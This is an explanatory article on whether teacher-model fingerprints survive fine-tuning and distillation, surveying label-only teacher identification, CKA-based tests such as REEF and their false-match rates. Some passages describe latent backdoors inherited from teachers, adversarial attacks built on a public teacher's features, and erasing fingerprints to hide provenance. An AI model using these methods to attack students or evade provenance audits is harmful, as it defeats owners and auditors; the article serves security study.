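# Do model fingerprints survive fine-tuning, and what erases a teacher's traces from a student network?

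## Teachers, students and fingerprints

A model fingerprint is a measurable property of a neural network that can identify the network's source. Most developers start with a network that somebody else has trained, called the teacher, and use it to make one for their own purpose, called the student. Some copy the teacher's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, while others train the student to imitate the teacher's answers without seeing its weights. In both cases the student can carry traces of its teacher, and security researchers have worked on finding those traces since at least 2018. How well the traces survive further training of the student is a newer and less settled question.

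### Inside a pet-photo classifier

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. In a program that uses one to sort photos into cats and dogs, each photo enters as a grid of numbers giving the colour of each pixel. The first layer multiplies these numbers by its weights, combines the results and passes the new numbers to the next layer. The last layer produces a single score, which the program reads as "cat" or "dog".

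A photo's features are the numbers that a layer produces for it. The *transfer learning* tutorial for TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, shows how to build this classifier on top of MobileNetV2, Google's public image model. MobileNetV2 comes already trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.4 million images in 1,000 categories. The model's early layers compute simple features that suit almost any picture, while its later layers are more specialised to its training images. With its final layer removed, and after some averaging, the network turns each photo into a list of 1,280 numbers. Another network trained on the same images would generally produce a different list for the same photo, and many fingerprint tests use such differences.

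Training is the search for good weights, and the usual method is gradient descent. The computer runs a batch of labelled photos through the network and calculates the loss, a number that measures how wrong the answers were. It then works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly (this is the gradient), and shifts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate scales the shift. In the plainest version of the method,

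new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient,

so a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.0001 lower the weight by 0.0002. The computer repeats this many thousands of times. For a large network the bill is considerable: Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, give the example of Google's InceptionV3, a 48-layer image model that took two weeks to train on eight graphics processors and about 1.28 million labelled images.

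### Two ways to reuse the weights

The developer of the pet classifier has 2,000 training photos, far too few to train a large network from scratch, but can get around the shortage by copying weights from a trained model. Wang and colleagues trained a student to recognise 65 people from ten pictures of each. It started with the weights of a face-recognition model and reached 93.47% accuracy, while the same architecture with random starting weights did little better than guessing.

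One way to reuse a teacher's weights is to freeze them, so that training can't change them. The pet developer copies MobileNetV2 without its final layer, freezes the copied weights, and adds a new final layer that turns the 1,280 features into a cat-or-dog score. Training changes only the new layer's 1,281 weights, one for each feature and one constant. *Transfer learning & fine-tuning* (fchollet, 2020) describes a similar exercise with a bigger teacher, in which 2,049 of about 20.9 million weights are trained. The frozen layers stay exactly as the teacher's owner published them, so teacher and student compute identical features for any photo.

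The developer can also update some of the copied layers, which is called fine-tuning. In the TensorFlow example, the developer first trains for ten passes through the photos with all the copied layers frozen, then unfreezes the last 54 of MobileNetV2's 154 layers and trains for ten more passes at a tenth of the earlier learning rate. Accuracy on photos outside the training set rises from about 97.5% to 98.5%. The features are no longer identical to the teacher's, and feature drift is how far they have moved for a given photo.

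A new final layer starts with random weights and makes large errors at first. If the copied layers were trainable from the start, fchollet warns, those errors would cause updates big enough to destroy the copied features. To keep what the teacher learned, developers usually train the new layer first and then adjust the old ones at a low learning rate. Preserving the teacher's features this way will also tend to preserve whatever in them identifies the teacher, even if nobody intends it.

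The need for accuracy also limits developers' choice of how many layers to freeze. Wang and colleagues tried several settings on each of four tasks and found that the best one depended on how closely the student's task resembled the teacher's. A face recogniser built on a face model did best with all copied layers frozen, at 98.55% accuracy. For traffic signs, with a teacher trained on ImageNet, freezing all copied layers gave only 62.51%, while freezing ten of the sixteen layers gave 96.16%. Flower recognition rose from 43.63% with all copied layers frozen to 95.59% with everything fine-tuned. A student whose task differs greatly from its teacher's therefore tends to get more retraining, whether or not its owner is trying to hide the teacher's traces.

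### Reusing only the answers

Distillation doesn't require access to the teacher's weights. Suppose a rival company cannot download the pet classifier but can send it photos over the internet. The rival collects many unlabelled pet pictures, records the classifier's answer to each, and trains a fresh network using those answers as labels. The pet classifier is now a teacher itself, and the rival's network is its student, though the two may have different layers and share no weights. Any trace in the student must have come from the classifier's answers, perhaps as a pattern of mistakes that the student learned along with the correct answers.

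A student with copied weights starts as a partial duplicate of its teacher, and fine-tuning moves it away from that starting point. A distilled student does not start as such a duplicate, but distillation draws its behaviour towards the teacher's. Evidence that a trace survives in one case therefore does not show whether it would survive in the other.

When the teacher is a language model, its answers are text. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...*, a September 2026 advisory, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models. The agencies acknowledged that distillation itself is a legitimate technique.

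### Natural and planted fingerprints

Training gives a network peculiarities that nobody intended. MobileNetV2, for example, has its own weights and its own way of turning photos into features, and it will behave unlike any other network on some odd images. A peculiarity is a natural fingerprint if a test can use it to identify the source. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2022) used one in *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*. They built pairs of images to which a teacher gives nearly the same features, and checked whether a student gave both the same label.

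A planted fingerprint is one that a model's owner adds deliberately. The owner might train a language model to give a fixed reply to a secret phrase, or write a pattern directly into its weights, and later check a suspect model for either one. In their survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) call natural fingerprints "intrinsic" and planted ones "invasive". They note that "fingerprint" once meant only the natural kind, while planted marks were called watermarks, and that many researchers now use "fingerprint" for both.

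A planted fingerprint has to be added before release, so it cannot help the owner of a model that is already public, as *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) points out. Natural fingerprints are available for any model, including old ones, but nobody designed them to be distinctive or durable. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways they fail in language models. Tests that compare weights can fail after someone transforms the weights, and tests that compare features can report high similarity between unrelated models.

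A useful fingerprint test must be both robust and unique. Robustness means that it still recognises true descendants of the source model after someone has modified them, and uniqueness means that it does not match unrelated models. A test that called every model a descendant would withstand any amount of fine-tuning, so a claim that a fingerprint survived means little without a false-match rate.

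### Who wants the trace to last

Teacher owners have an obvious reason to trace models derived from their own. Xu and colleagues recount two cases. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a large language model to Hugging Face, and Mistral's chief executive later confirmed that it was an internal model leaked by an employee of a business customer. The same year a team released Llama3-V, which was derived from another group's MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 without proper credit, and withdrew it after public scrutiny. In both cases somebody admitted what had happened. If nobody does, the owner needs other evidence, and by then the suspect model may have had a good deal of further training. Chen and colleagues add a motive that has little to do with money. An owner may object to a model being used for facial recognition or weapons classification, and would need some way to trace students built for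 those purposes.

Auditors have a different reason, which is that a flaw in a popular teacher can spread to every student built on it. *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) demonstrated this with latent backdoors, hidden responses that an attacker plants in a teacher and that students then inherit. The attacks worked on recognisers of traffic signs, irises and politicians' faces. If the pet classifier's teacher contained such a flaw, an auditor would want to know which other products had the same teacher, and their makers might not remember or might not say. Chen and colleagues tried their test for this purpose. It picked the right teacher from six candidates for 19 of 27 students with backdoored teachers and 15 of 27 with clean ones, which is well above chance but far from dependable. The hard part was telling a clean teacher from its backdoored version, because the researchers had made the backdoored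 version by fine-tuning the clean one.

### Who wants it gone

A student's owner may have legitimate reasons to keep its teacher secret. Finding a teacher that suits the task takes work, and Chen and colleagues count the choice as part of the owner's intellectual property. Security is the stronger reason, because an attacker who knows the teacher can prepare much of an attack without interacting with the student.

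Wang and colleagues showed how an attacker can use a public teacher model to fool its student. Suppose an attacker wants the pet classifier to label a certain cat photo "dog", and knows that the student's frozen layers were copied from MobileNetV2. The attacker downloads MobileNetV2 and adjusts the cat photo's pixels, by amounts too small to notice, until its features are close to those of a dog photo. The student's final layer receives only these features, so if they match a dog's, it outputs "dog", whatever weights the developer gave that layer and however private the training photos were.

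The attack worked best on students whose copied layers were all frozen. It produced the intended wrong answer in 92.6% of attempts on the face recogniser, compared with 43.7% on the partly frozen traffic-sign model and 1.1% on the fully fine-tuned flower model. The tasks also differed, so these figures don't isolate the effect of freezing. The traffic-sign model alone gives better evidence, because the attack worked best when it imitated features at layer 10, the last frozen layer, and worse at deeper layers, where fine-tuning had moved the student away from its teacher.

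*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) similarly reports that an attacker who has the weights of the public base model can attack the student about as well as one who knows everything else about how the student was made. Chen and colleagues cloned image classifiers by querying them, and found that clones that started from the correct teacher were more accurate and behaved more like the original than clones trained from scratch.

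There are a limited number of good public models for common image tasks, so an attacker can often start from a short list of possible teachers and needs a fingerprint test only to choose among them. To prevent this, the student's owner has to make the test fail, either by hiding the teacher's trace or by removing it, which is called erasure. An owner who copied a teacher in breach of its licence would also want the test to fail.

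### The question left open in 2022

Chen and colleagues worked with image classifiers and expected their approach to carry over to language models, but did not test this. They could often still identify a student's teacher after fine-tuning had changed some of the copied layers, although their accuracy tended to drop as more layers changed. In a short future-work entry called "Fingerprint erase", they wrote that the fingerprint "may still exist even after finetuning". They left it to later work to find out which factors affect the fingerprint and to look for ways of erasing it from students as a defence.

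## How a teacher is recognised from a student's labels

The trace that Chen and colleagues wanted to erase lies in the teacher's features, which an outsider never sees. Someone who queries the pet classifier over the internet gets back only "cat" or "dog". The 2022 test uses labels like these to identify the teacher.

### The 2018 test, which needed scores

Wang and colleagues had already solved an easier version of the problem in 2018, for students that return a confidence score for every class. Each student had frozen layers copied from its teacher and one new layer on top. The new layer multiplies the features from the copied layers by its weights and adds a constant for each class. If an image's features were all zero, the scores would depend only on these constants, which were nearly equal in trained students. For each candidate teacher, Wang and colleagues searched for an image that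 brought that teacher's features as close to zero as possible, then sent it to the student. Nearly equal scores indicated that the student was copied from that candidate. If it was copied from a different teacher, the image did not bring the student's features close to zero, and the scores were as uneven as usual.

The Gini coefficient measures this unevenness on a scale from 0 (all classes have equal scores) to 1 (one class has the entire score). Across seven students, images made for the right teacher gave values below 0.06, and images made for a wrong one gave values above 0.44. A tester can't compute the coefficient when a service returns only a label, without the scores.

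### Two images with the same features

The method of Chen and colleagues needs only the label from the student. The tester also needs the candidate teachers' public weights and a supply of ordinary photos, but no knowledge of the student's training data.

For a photo x and a candidate teacher, the tester looks for a different image x′ to which the teacher gives nearly the same features. The photo and the synthetic image together make a fingerprinting pair. If F(x) stands for the list of features that the teacher computes for x, then

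x′ = the image z that makes ‖F(z) − F(x)‖ as small as possible.

The bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance: subtract one list from the other, square the differences, add them up and take the square root.

The search uses gradient descent, as training does, but it changes the pixels and keeps the weights fixed. It starts from a plain grey image and, over 30,000 steps, brings the image's features closer to the photo's. To keep each pixel between 0 and 255, the program writes it as 127.5 × (tanh(w) + 1) and adjusts w instead, since tanh lies between −1 and 1. Rounding the finished pixels to whole numbers disturbs the match a little, so the tester checks that the teacher gives the rounded image the same label as the photo, and makes a new synthetic image if it doesn't.

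A toy example shows how a tester can use such a pair to tell two teachers apart. Suppose images have only three pixels. Teacher A computes two features, the sum of the first two pixels and the value of the third. Teacher B computes the value of the first pixel and the sum of the other two. The tester starts with a photo whose pixels are 10, 20 and 30, and a search on teacher A produces an image whose pixels are 25, 5 and 30.

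| | Features of the photo (10, 20, 30) | Features of the synthetic image (25, 5, 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 30, 30 | 30, 30 |
| Teacher B | 10, 50 | 25, 35 |

Any student that keeps A's layers frozen must give the two images the same label, because its new layers receive identical numbers for both. A student of B that answers "cat" when the first feature is below 20 and "dog" otherwise will label the photo "cat" and the synthetic image "dog". A different student of B might give both the same label, so the tester needs many pairs. In a real network the features match only approximately, so even a student of A will sometimes give the two images different labels.

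### Counting the matches

The tester makes perhaps 100 pairs for each candidate and sends both images of every pair to the student. The matching proportion is the share of pairs on which the student's two labels agree. The tester names the candidate with the highest matching proportion, or no candidate at all if that proportion falls below a threshold. For a student with c classes, the threshold is

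max(1.5/c, 0.3).

A student that guessed evenly among its c classes would match on 1/c of the pairs, so a threshold of 1.5/c is 50% above chance. With 100 classes that would be only 0.015, so there is also a fixed minimum of 0.3, which Chen and colleagues chose after trying a range of thresholds on students they had trained to recognise clothing. The minimum applies to students with five or more classes. For the two-class pet classifier, the threshold is 0.75.

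Suppose the suspect student sorts photos into ten kinds of animal, and the tester has three candidate teachers, with 100 pairs made for each. The student's labels agree on 82 of the pairs for MobileNetV2, 24 for ResNet18 and 17 for VGG16. The highest proportion, 0.82, is above the threshold of 0.3, so the tester names MobileNetV2. If the labels had agreed on only 20 of the MobileNetV2 pairs, the highest proportion would have been ResNet18's 0.24, and the tester would have named no teacher.

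Chen and colleagues also report how clearly the winner stands out, using its eccentricity: the gap between the highest and second-highest matching proportions, divided by the standard deviation of all of them. In the example, it is (0.82 − 0.24) / 0.29, or 2.0. Proportions of 0.86, 0.80 and 0.74 would also produce a winner, but with an eccentricity of only 1.2. Eccentricity indicates confidence in the match and is not used to choose the teacher.

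Making the pairs takes a lot of computing, but the tester does it on their own machine and only once per teacher. They can use the same pairs on any number of suspect models.

### Results with frozen layers

Chen and colleagues used seven public teachers, all trained on ImageNet. Two share the AlexNet design but come from different providers, which checks that the test responds to the trained weights and not only to the architecture. For each teacher, they built students for six tasks: telling cats from dogs, reading handwritten digits, three kinds of general object recognition, and tagging faces with 40 yes-or-no attributes. They gave each combination three different heads (the new layers added on top of the copied ones), for a total of 7 × 6 × 3 = 126 students. They froze all the copied layers. The photos for the fingerprinting pairs came from a separate public collection unrelated to the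 students' training data.

With 100 pairs per candidate, the true teacher had the highest matching proportion for all 126 students. Fifty pairs were also enough, so testing seven candidates requires sending the student 700 images. In a separate comparison on 42 students that returned scores, the label-only test was about as accurate as the 2018 test with more than ten pairs per candidate.

These students all had a teacher on the tester's list. Chen and colleagues also tried 18 students of GoogLeNet, a teacher that wasn't on it. The test correctly returned "none" for 13 of them and assigned a wrong teacher to the other five. It also assigned a teacher to five of 36 models that had been trained from scratch without one. In total, ten of the 54 models were falsely matched, or nearly one in five.

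This may not matter much to an attacker, for whom a wrong guess wastes some effort. To an owner who wants to accuse somebody of copying, it matters more than the perfect score on the 126. The sample is too small to estimate the rate precisely, and Chen and colleagues then mostly set the problem aside, assuming for the rest of their experiments that the tester had every possible teacher. Their study is therefore much stronger evidence that the test can identify the right teacher from a complete list than that it can detect an incomplete one.

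### When a match means little

Some wrong candidates scored very high. One student that classified handwritten digits had VGG19 as its teacher, yet its labels agreed on 86% of the pairs made for AlexNet. Synthetic images often look like coloured noise, and a digit classifier has no sensible category for noise or for a photo of a bus, so it may label nearly all of them as the same digit. If a student answered "1" to everything, every pair made for every candidate would match, and the matches would contain no information about the teacher.

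The number of classes also matters. Chen and colleagues tested pairs made for VGG19 on students of VGG16, a closely related network. Three cat-or-dog students matched on 66%, 76% and 86% of the pairs. Three students with 100 classes matched on 13%, 4% and 8%, because accidental agreement is much less likely with 100 possible answers.

To discount empty matches, Chen and colleagues discard the matched pairs that have the most common label. The remaining pairs form the supporting set. If a digit reader matches on 60 pairs, with 45 labelled "8", nine labelled "3" and six labelled "1", the supporting set has 15 pairs. If 56 of the 60 were labelled "8", it would have only four. The stricter version of the test accepts a result only when the supporting set has at least seven pairs. Otherwise, the tester sends more pairs or gives up.

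Chen and colleagues chose seven matching pairs so that the probability of matching by chance would be no more than 0.01. The calculation assumes a student whose labels have nothing to do with the candidate's features, and which gives out each label with some fixed probability. Its most probable label may be very common, but no other label can have a probability above 1/2, since the two together would then exceed 1. So if the photo in a pair gets one of these other labels, the synthetic image gets the same one with a probability of at most 1/2. The probability that K such pairs all match is therefore at most (1/2)^K, which is 0.016 for six pairs and 0.008 for seven. Removing the most common label among the matches keeps this bound valid whichever label the student favours.

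The calculation is sound for seven pairs picked in advance, but the tester collects the matches from as many as 100 pairs after seeing the answers, which makes seven much easier to reach by luck. A student that tossed a coin between "cat" and "dog" would match on about 50 of 100 pairs, roughly 25 for each label. Its supporting set would be far larger than seven, though the ordinary threshold of 0.75 would still reject it. The test's real error rate is therefore not 0.01. Ruling out a random student also doesn't show that the candidate is the right teacher, since a student of another network isn't random either. The supporting set is better understood as a guard against students that give almost everything one label.

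It does this well in the experiments. The table gives results for the 126 students, all of which had a teacher on the list.

| Pairs per candidate | Students correctly traced | Students with at least seven supporting labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 |
| 5 | 106 | 0 |
| 10 | 120 | 32 |
| 20 | 123 | 97 |
| 50 | 126 | 125 |
| 100 | 126 | 126 |

Every student in the last column was correctly traced. The stricter rule was more useful when the tester had no photos and started from random pixels. Students tended to put random images into a single class, and even with 100 pairs per candidate the basic test was right for only 82 of the 126 students. Only 41 students passed the stricter rule, and the test was right about all of them. The test works better with photos that resemble the student's own training data, because the student gives them a wider variety of labels.

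### Why deep features identify a teacher better

So far the tester has known how many of the teacher's layers the student copied. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues dropped this assumption and also had the students copy fewer layers. They divided each network into blocks, separated by the pooling layers that shrink the image, and discarded the last one or two blocks before building the students. The copied layers stayed frozen. The tester made pairs at increasing depths and stopped when no candidate reached the threshold.

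The test still traced all 126 students when the last block was discarded, but only 83 (about 66%) when the last two were. Even without those two blocks, the students contained exact copies of a large part of their teachers, but their labels no longer identified those teachers reliably.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to early layers being less specialised than later ones. Early features record edges, dots and textures, so the search can only match them by reproducing most of the photo's visible detail. In their illustrations, an aeroplane remains recognisable in the images made from early blocks. Almost any network will give such a near-copy the same label as the original, whatever its teacher. Images made from the deepest blocks look like abstract noise, and there is little reason to expect an unrelated network to give one the same label as the aeroplane photo.

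In the toy example, teacher A reduces three pixels to two numbers, so many different images share the features 30, 30. If an earlier layer still kept all three pixels separate, only the photo itself would have the photo's features. The pair would then be two copies of the photo, which would match on every student. The test depends on the information a teacher discards, and a network has discarded the most by its last layers.

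Those last layers are also the ones developers most often retrain, so ordinary fine-tuning changes the features the test depends on most. A defender can change them deliberately too.

### Tests since 2022

*FBI* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) avoids synthetic images by using ordinary photos that different networks label differently. The experiments covered 35 public ImageNet models and modified versions of them, more than 1,000 networks in all. When the suspect was a network the tester already had, fewer than three photos were often enough to identify it. But the suspects still sorted images into ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so the tester could compare their mistakes directly with those of known models. The pet classifier has replaced those categories with "cat" and "dog", so the tester can no longer make this comparison.

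The teachers in the 2022 study were all convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and relate each patch to the others. In *Pre-trained Encoder Inference*, Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested feature matching on five convolutional networks and the vision transformer from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. They used each network as the frozen base of three classifiers. Their method doesn't need the candidates' weights, because it estimates the gradient by making small random changes to an image and recording how the features respond. This takes about a million queries per candidate, at an estimated cost of $100.

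The test identified the right teacher for 16 of the 18 classifiers and named none for the other two. It correctly named CLIP all three times, but on matching proportions of 50%, 16% and 2%. The 2% was a single agreement among 50 synthetic images. It was enough because the other candidates had no agreements, and Fu and colleagues judge each score only by how far it exceeds the others, with no minimum. Under the 2022 threshold, two of the three CLIP results would have been "none". When Fu and colleagues removed the true teacher from the candidates for the six classifiers trained on one of the datasets, the test wrongly named another network for one of them, although the paper's introduction says the test never makes such errors.

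They also tested LLaVA-1.5, a chat model that accepts images and contains an unmodified copy of OpenAI's CLIP transformer. A chat model doesn't return class labels, so they asked it to rate the similarity of the two images in each pair from 0 to 1. The correct transformer scored highest of seven related candidates, at 0.73, and the next scored 0.66. When they removed the correct one, the test found no match. This is a striking result for a system that outputs only text, but it comes from a single system whose image layers had not been modified.

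Recognition is easier for someone who can see the models' features. *The Cross-Architecture Substrate* (2026) compares the features of modern image models and reports that their similarity distinguished same-family pairs from unrelated pairs with an AUC of 0.92. This means that a randomly chosen same-family pair scored higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair about 92% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The result shows that a model's family can be recognised, which is weaker than naming its teacher.

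*UniReFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the 2022 method as a baseline for its own. The teacher was a ResNet-18, a convolutional classifier, and Geng and colleagues compared models derived from it with 50 independently trained ones. They were mainly interested in thieves who reuse a classifier's copied layers for another task, such as drawing boxes around objects or outlining them pixel by pixel. Those students no longer return one label per image, so the researchers made synthetic images in the original way but compared which kinds of object the student found in them. This adapted test reached AUCs between 0.77 and 0.95. On students that were still classifiers, the unadapted method reached an AUC of 1.000 after fine-tuning on the original task, and between 0.41 and 0.63 after distillation.

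## What counts as survival

A fingerprint has survived if, after a stated amount of further training, a stated test still separates the source's descendants from unrelated models. Suppose the owner of MobileNetV2 compares it with a pet classifier that was built on it and heavily fine-tuned, and gets a similarity score of 0.85 out of 1. If classifiers built on other teachers score about 0.3 against MobileNetV2, the fingerprint has survived. If they also score 0.85, the test can't separate descendants from unrelated models, even if fine-tuning barely lowered the score.

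When a test has a fixed threshold, the true positive rate measures robustness as the share of real descendants that reach the threshold. The true negative rate measures uniqueness as the share of unrelated models that stay below it. A tester can raise either rate to 100% by moving the threshold far enough, but this lowers the other.

### Comparing features with CKA

Much of the evidence about language models relies on a similarity score called centered kernel alignment (CKA). *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a CKA-based fingerprint test, also called REEF, for language models whose internal features the tester can read.

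Comparing two models' features number by number makes little sense. The first feature in one model needn't correspond to the first in the other, and one model may have more features than the other. CKA instead compares how each model relates the inputs to one another. The tester runs the same n inputs through both models and subtracts from each feature its average over those inputs. For every pair of inputs i and j, the tester then multiplies the first model's features for i by its features for j, one by one, and adds up the products. The result, K_ij, is large when the model treats the two inputs alike. The second model gives a similar table, L_ij, and

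CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²),

where the sums run over all pairs, including each input paired with itself. A score of 1 means that the two tables have the same pattern, and 0 means that they have nothing in common.

Suppose two models each compute one feature for three photos. After subtracting the averages, the first model's values are −1, 0 and 1, and the second's are −1, −1 and 2. The products K_ij L_ij add up to 9, and the squared entries of K and L add up to 4 and 36, so CKA is 9/√(4 × 36), or 0.75. Reordering a model's features or multiplying them all by the same nonzero number doesn't change the score, so a thief can't use either change to evade the test.

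### How random numbers scored 0.976

Tang and colleagues replaced two models' features with two independently generated sets of random numbers and computed the CKA between them. With 200 inputs and 8,192 features per input, the unrelated sets still scored 0.976.

This happens because the tables include each input's product with itself. If the features are random numbers of typical size 1, that product is about 8,192. The product of two different inputs is usually about 90 in size, because positive and negative terms mostly cancel. Both tables therefore have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, and CKA counts the shared diagonal as agreement. For n inputs and d features, the score is roughly d/(d + n), which here is 8,192/8,392, or 0.976. Using more inputs reduces the bias. Tang and colleagues also applied a standard correction that leaves out the diagonal and adjusts for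 the averages, and the score fell to 0.001.

The bias is much smaller for real models. When Tang and colleagues ran REEF on 14 language models, the correction lowered the average score of unrelated pairs only from 0.718 to 0.646, so most of the similarity was real.

### Similar models without a common ancestor

Tang and colleagues then took seven pretrained language models, none derived from another, and gave them 200 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. Even after correction, the models' CKA scores averaged 0.69 and ranged from 0.61 to 0.80. The highest score was between two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which may well have had similar training data. But Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which come from different companies, reached 0.774. When the researchers replaced all the weights with random ones, the average fell to 0.46, so the models' shared general design accounts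 for some of the similarity and training adds more. Tang and colleagues suggest that models trained on similar text for similar purposes learn similar features.

Two related models can score lower than two unrelated ones. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.674 with its own instruction-tuned version and 0.685 with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, so any threshold low enough to count the first pair as related would also count the second.

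One of REEF's reported successes shows how this can mislead. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested FuseLLM-7B, a model made by merging Llama-2-7B, OpenLLaMA and MPT through their output probabilities. It scored 0.9996 with Llama-2-7B, 0.67 with OpenLLaMA and 0.62 with MPT, and they counted all three as correct identifications. CKA is the cosine of an angle between two tables, so a score of 0.9996 corresponds to an angle of less than two degrees. If all the scores came from the same inputs and layer, Llama-2-7B itself would score between 0.65 and 0.69 with OpenLLaMA, and between 0.60 and 0.64 with MPT, without any merging. The two lower scores are therefore no evidence that OpenLLaMA or MPT left a trace.

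Scores for unrelated models also vary widely between studies. Zhang, Liu and colleagues reported an average of 0.24 between Llama-2-7B and unrelated models, against 0.96 for its descendants. *FNF* (2026) reports 0.37 and 0.42 between the chat version of Llama-2-7B and two models with the same architecture but different training data. *SELF* (2025) compares Llama-2-7B with seven unrelated models on five sets of inputs and reports REEF scores that vary with the inputs, reaching 0.68 on a set called SST2. Whether a score of 0.6 indicates a clear match could therefore depend on the inputs.

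### Six tests at a threshold of 0.5

Tang and colleagues compared REEF with four other published tests and with their own test, TrFP. Their 14 sources were the base and instruction-tuned models of seven families, and they looked for them among 56 models, which included fine-tuned, merged, compressed and distilled versions. That gave 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones, with slightly fewer for PCS because it can't handle one of the compressed formats.

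| Test | What it compares | Average, related | Average, unrelated | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Weights | 0.906 | 0.034 | 91.7% | 100% |
| ICS | Combinations of weights that shuffling leaves unchanged | 0.933 | 0.003 | 93.9% | 100% |
| REEF | Features at one layer | 0.889 | 0.728 | 100% | 0% |
| CREF | Features along directions that stand for concepts | 0.898 | 0.692 | 100% | 2.1% |
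| AttnDiff | Changes in attention when one word in a prompt changes | 0.988 | 0.751 | 100% | 28.6% |
| TrFP | How far features move from layer to layer | 0.887 | 0.248 | 100% | 100% |

At this threshold, REEF recognised every descendant but also classified every unrelated model as a descendant, so its average of 0.889 for related pairs is not good evidence of survival on its own. The weight-based tests made no false matches but missed a few true relatives.

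TrFP's perfect score calls for some caution because its inventors ran the comparison. The 672 unrelated pairs also come from only seven families, so they amount to far fewer than 672 independent checks. And a score of 0.5 doesn't mean the same thing for every test, because CKA runs from 0 to 1, while TrFP averages cosines that can run from −1 to 1. Tang and colleagues took the 0.5 threshold from earlier work, including REEF's, but a higher one would have rejected more unrelated models in the three tests that use CKA. *The Cross-Architecture Substrate* tested image models with a calibrated version of CKA and found a median score of 0.669 for models of the same family and 0.547 for unrelated ones. A threshold of 0.5 would accept most of the unrelated pairs, although the scores separate the two groups fairly well.

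In *Beyond QA Matching*, Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026) tested REEF without a fixed threshold on 22 models with documented parents and 19 candidate parents. They first rescaled every feature to the same spread, which keeps a few very large features from dominating the score, and they describe this as REEF's own convention. REEF separated true parents from models of other families with an AUC of 0.968, which is hard to reconcile with REEF having no uniqueness. Wu is also one of TrFP's inventors, so this result does not come from a group competing with TrFP.

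Differences in such preparation might explain part of the conflict between the studies. The choice of models can't explain all of it, because the scores differ even for the same pair. Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B-ShareGPT is a cut-down and retrained version of Llama-2-7B. Zhang, Liu and colleagues reported a REEF similarity of 0.97 between the two, while Tang and colleagues measured 0.42.

The results for AttnDiff conflict too. In *ATTNDIFF*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported an average of 0.16 for eight unrelated models, whereas Tang and colleagues found 0.751 in their own pool. Both groups used 60 pairs of prompts, but the wording may have differed, which can change the average considerably. In the AttnDiff experiments, shortening the prompts from about 30 words to ten doubled the average for unrelated models to 0.34.

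Zhang, Xu and colleagues also ran their own comparison, with 36 descendants of Llama-2-7B and 33 unrelated models. At a threshold of 0.5, REEF recognised 28 of the descendants and made no false matches, the reverse of its result in the table. But many of the REEF scores in their paper match the original ones to four decimal places, so this is not a fully independent check. AttnDiff recognised all 36 descendants at a threshold of 0.25, but its precision of 82% means that it also matched eight of the 33 unrelated models. Neither the REEF nor the AttnDiff team appears to have published a reply to Tang and colleagues.

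Until someone resolves these conflicts, it is best to compare a descendant's score with the scores of unrelated models from the same study, measured with the same inputs and code.

### A teacher and its altered copy

A student's teacher is easier to tell apart from unrelated models than from a slightly altered copy of itself, but a tester may need to do both. In Chen and colleagues' backdoor experiment, the six candidate teachers were three clean image models and a backdoored version of each. The test was correct for 34 of the 54 students.

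Identifying the right pair of teachers every time, then guessing at random between the clean and backdoored versions, would give about 27 correct answers. The actual test may therefore have had little ability to distinguish a teacher from its altered copy.

This weakness arises partly because the clean teacher's fingerprint survived the fine-tuning that added the backdoor, so both versions carried it and passed it to their students. A fingerprint that no fine-tuning could change would not help tell the two versions apart. Whether the test succeeded depends on its purpose. An owner tracing unlicensed use might only need to know that a student descends from some version of the model, while an auditor looking for a backdoor needs to know which version.

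The same difficulty appears in language models. In the study by Zeng and colleagues, REEF had a high AUC in comparisons with other model families, but it ranked the true parent first for only 15 of the 22 models when the candidates included the parent's close relatives. Zeng and colleagues' own test, BReF, makes small edits to multiple-choice questions, such as adding a space or rewording an instruction, and records how the probabilities of the four answers shift. It ranked the parent first for all 22 models using the 25 most responsive questions for each pair of models, but for only 19 using 100 questions. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) deliberately varies the similarity of the possible sources to examine how this affects a test's ability to attribute a text.

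### A fingerprint picked up in conversation

A model can also show another model's fingerprint without descending from it or training on its answers. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) studied companies that resell access to language models. A dishonest reseller could let the advertised model write the first four replies of a conversation, then switch to a cheaper model that receives the conversation so far and continues it.

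Tian trained a classifier to recognise models from their writing, and set its threshold so that it wrongly rejected about 5% of the advertised model's own replies. In one test, the advertised model was Claude Sonnet 5.5. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote the whole conversation, the classifier recognised that the fifth reply was not Sonnet's in 97% of cases. This fell to 72% when Sonnet wrote the first four replies and DeepSeek wrote only the fifth. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from the same maker as Sonnet, the rate fell from 87% to 54%.

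DeepSeek's model resembled Sonnet because it imitated the style of the earlier replies. When Tian had those replies rewritten in the style of a third model, keeping their content, the next reply became more like that third model's. DeepSeek's model copied little text directly, as only 1.3% of its eight-word sequences occurred in the earlier conversation. No weights changed, so the resemblance came from the conversation and is not evidence of how DeepSeek's model was made.

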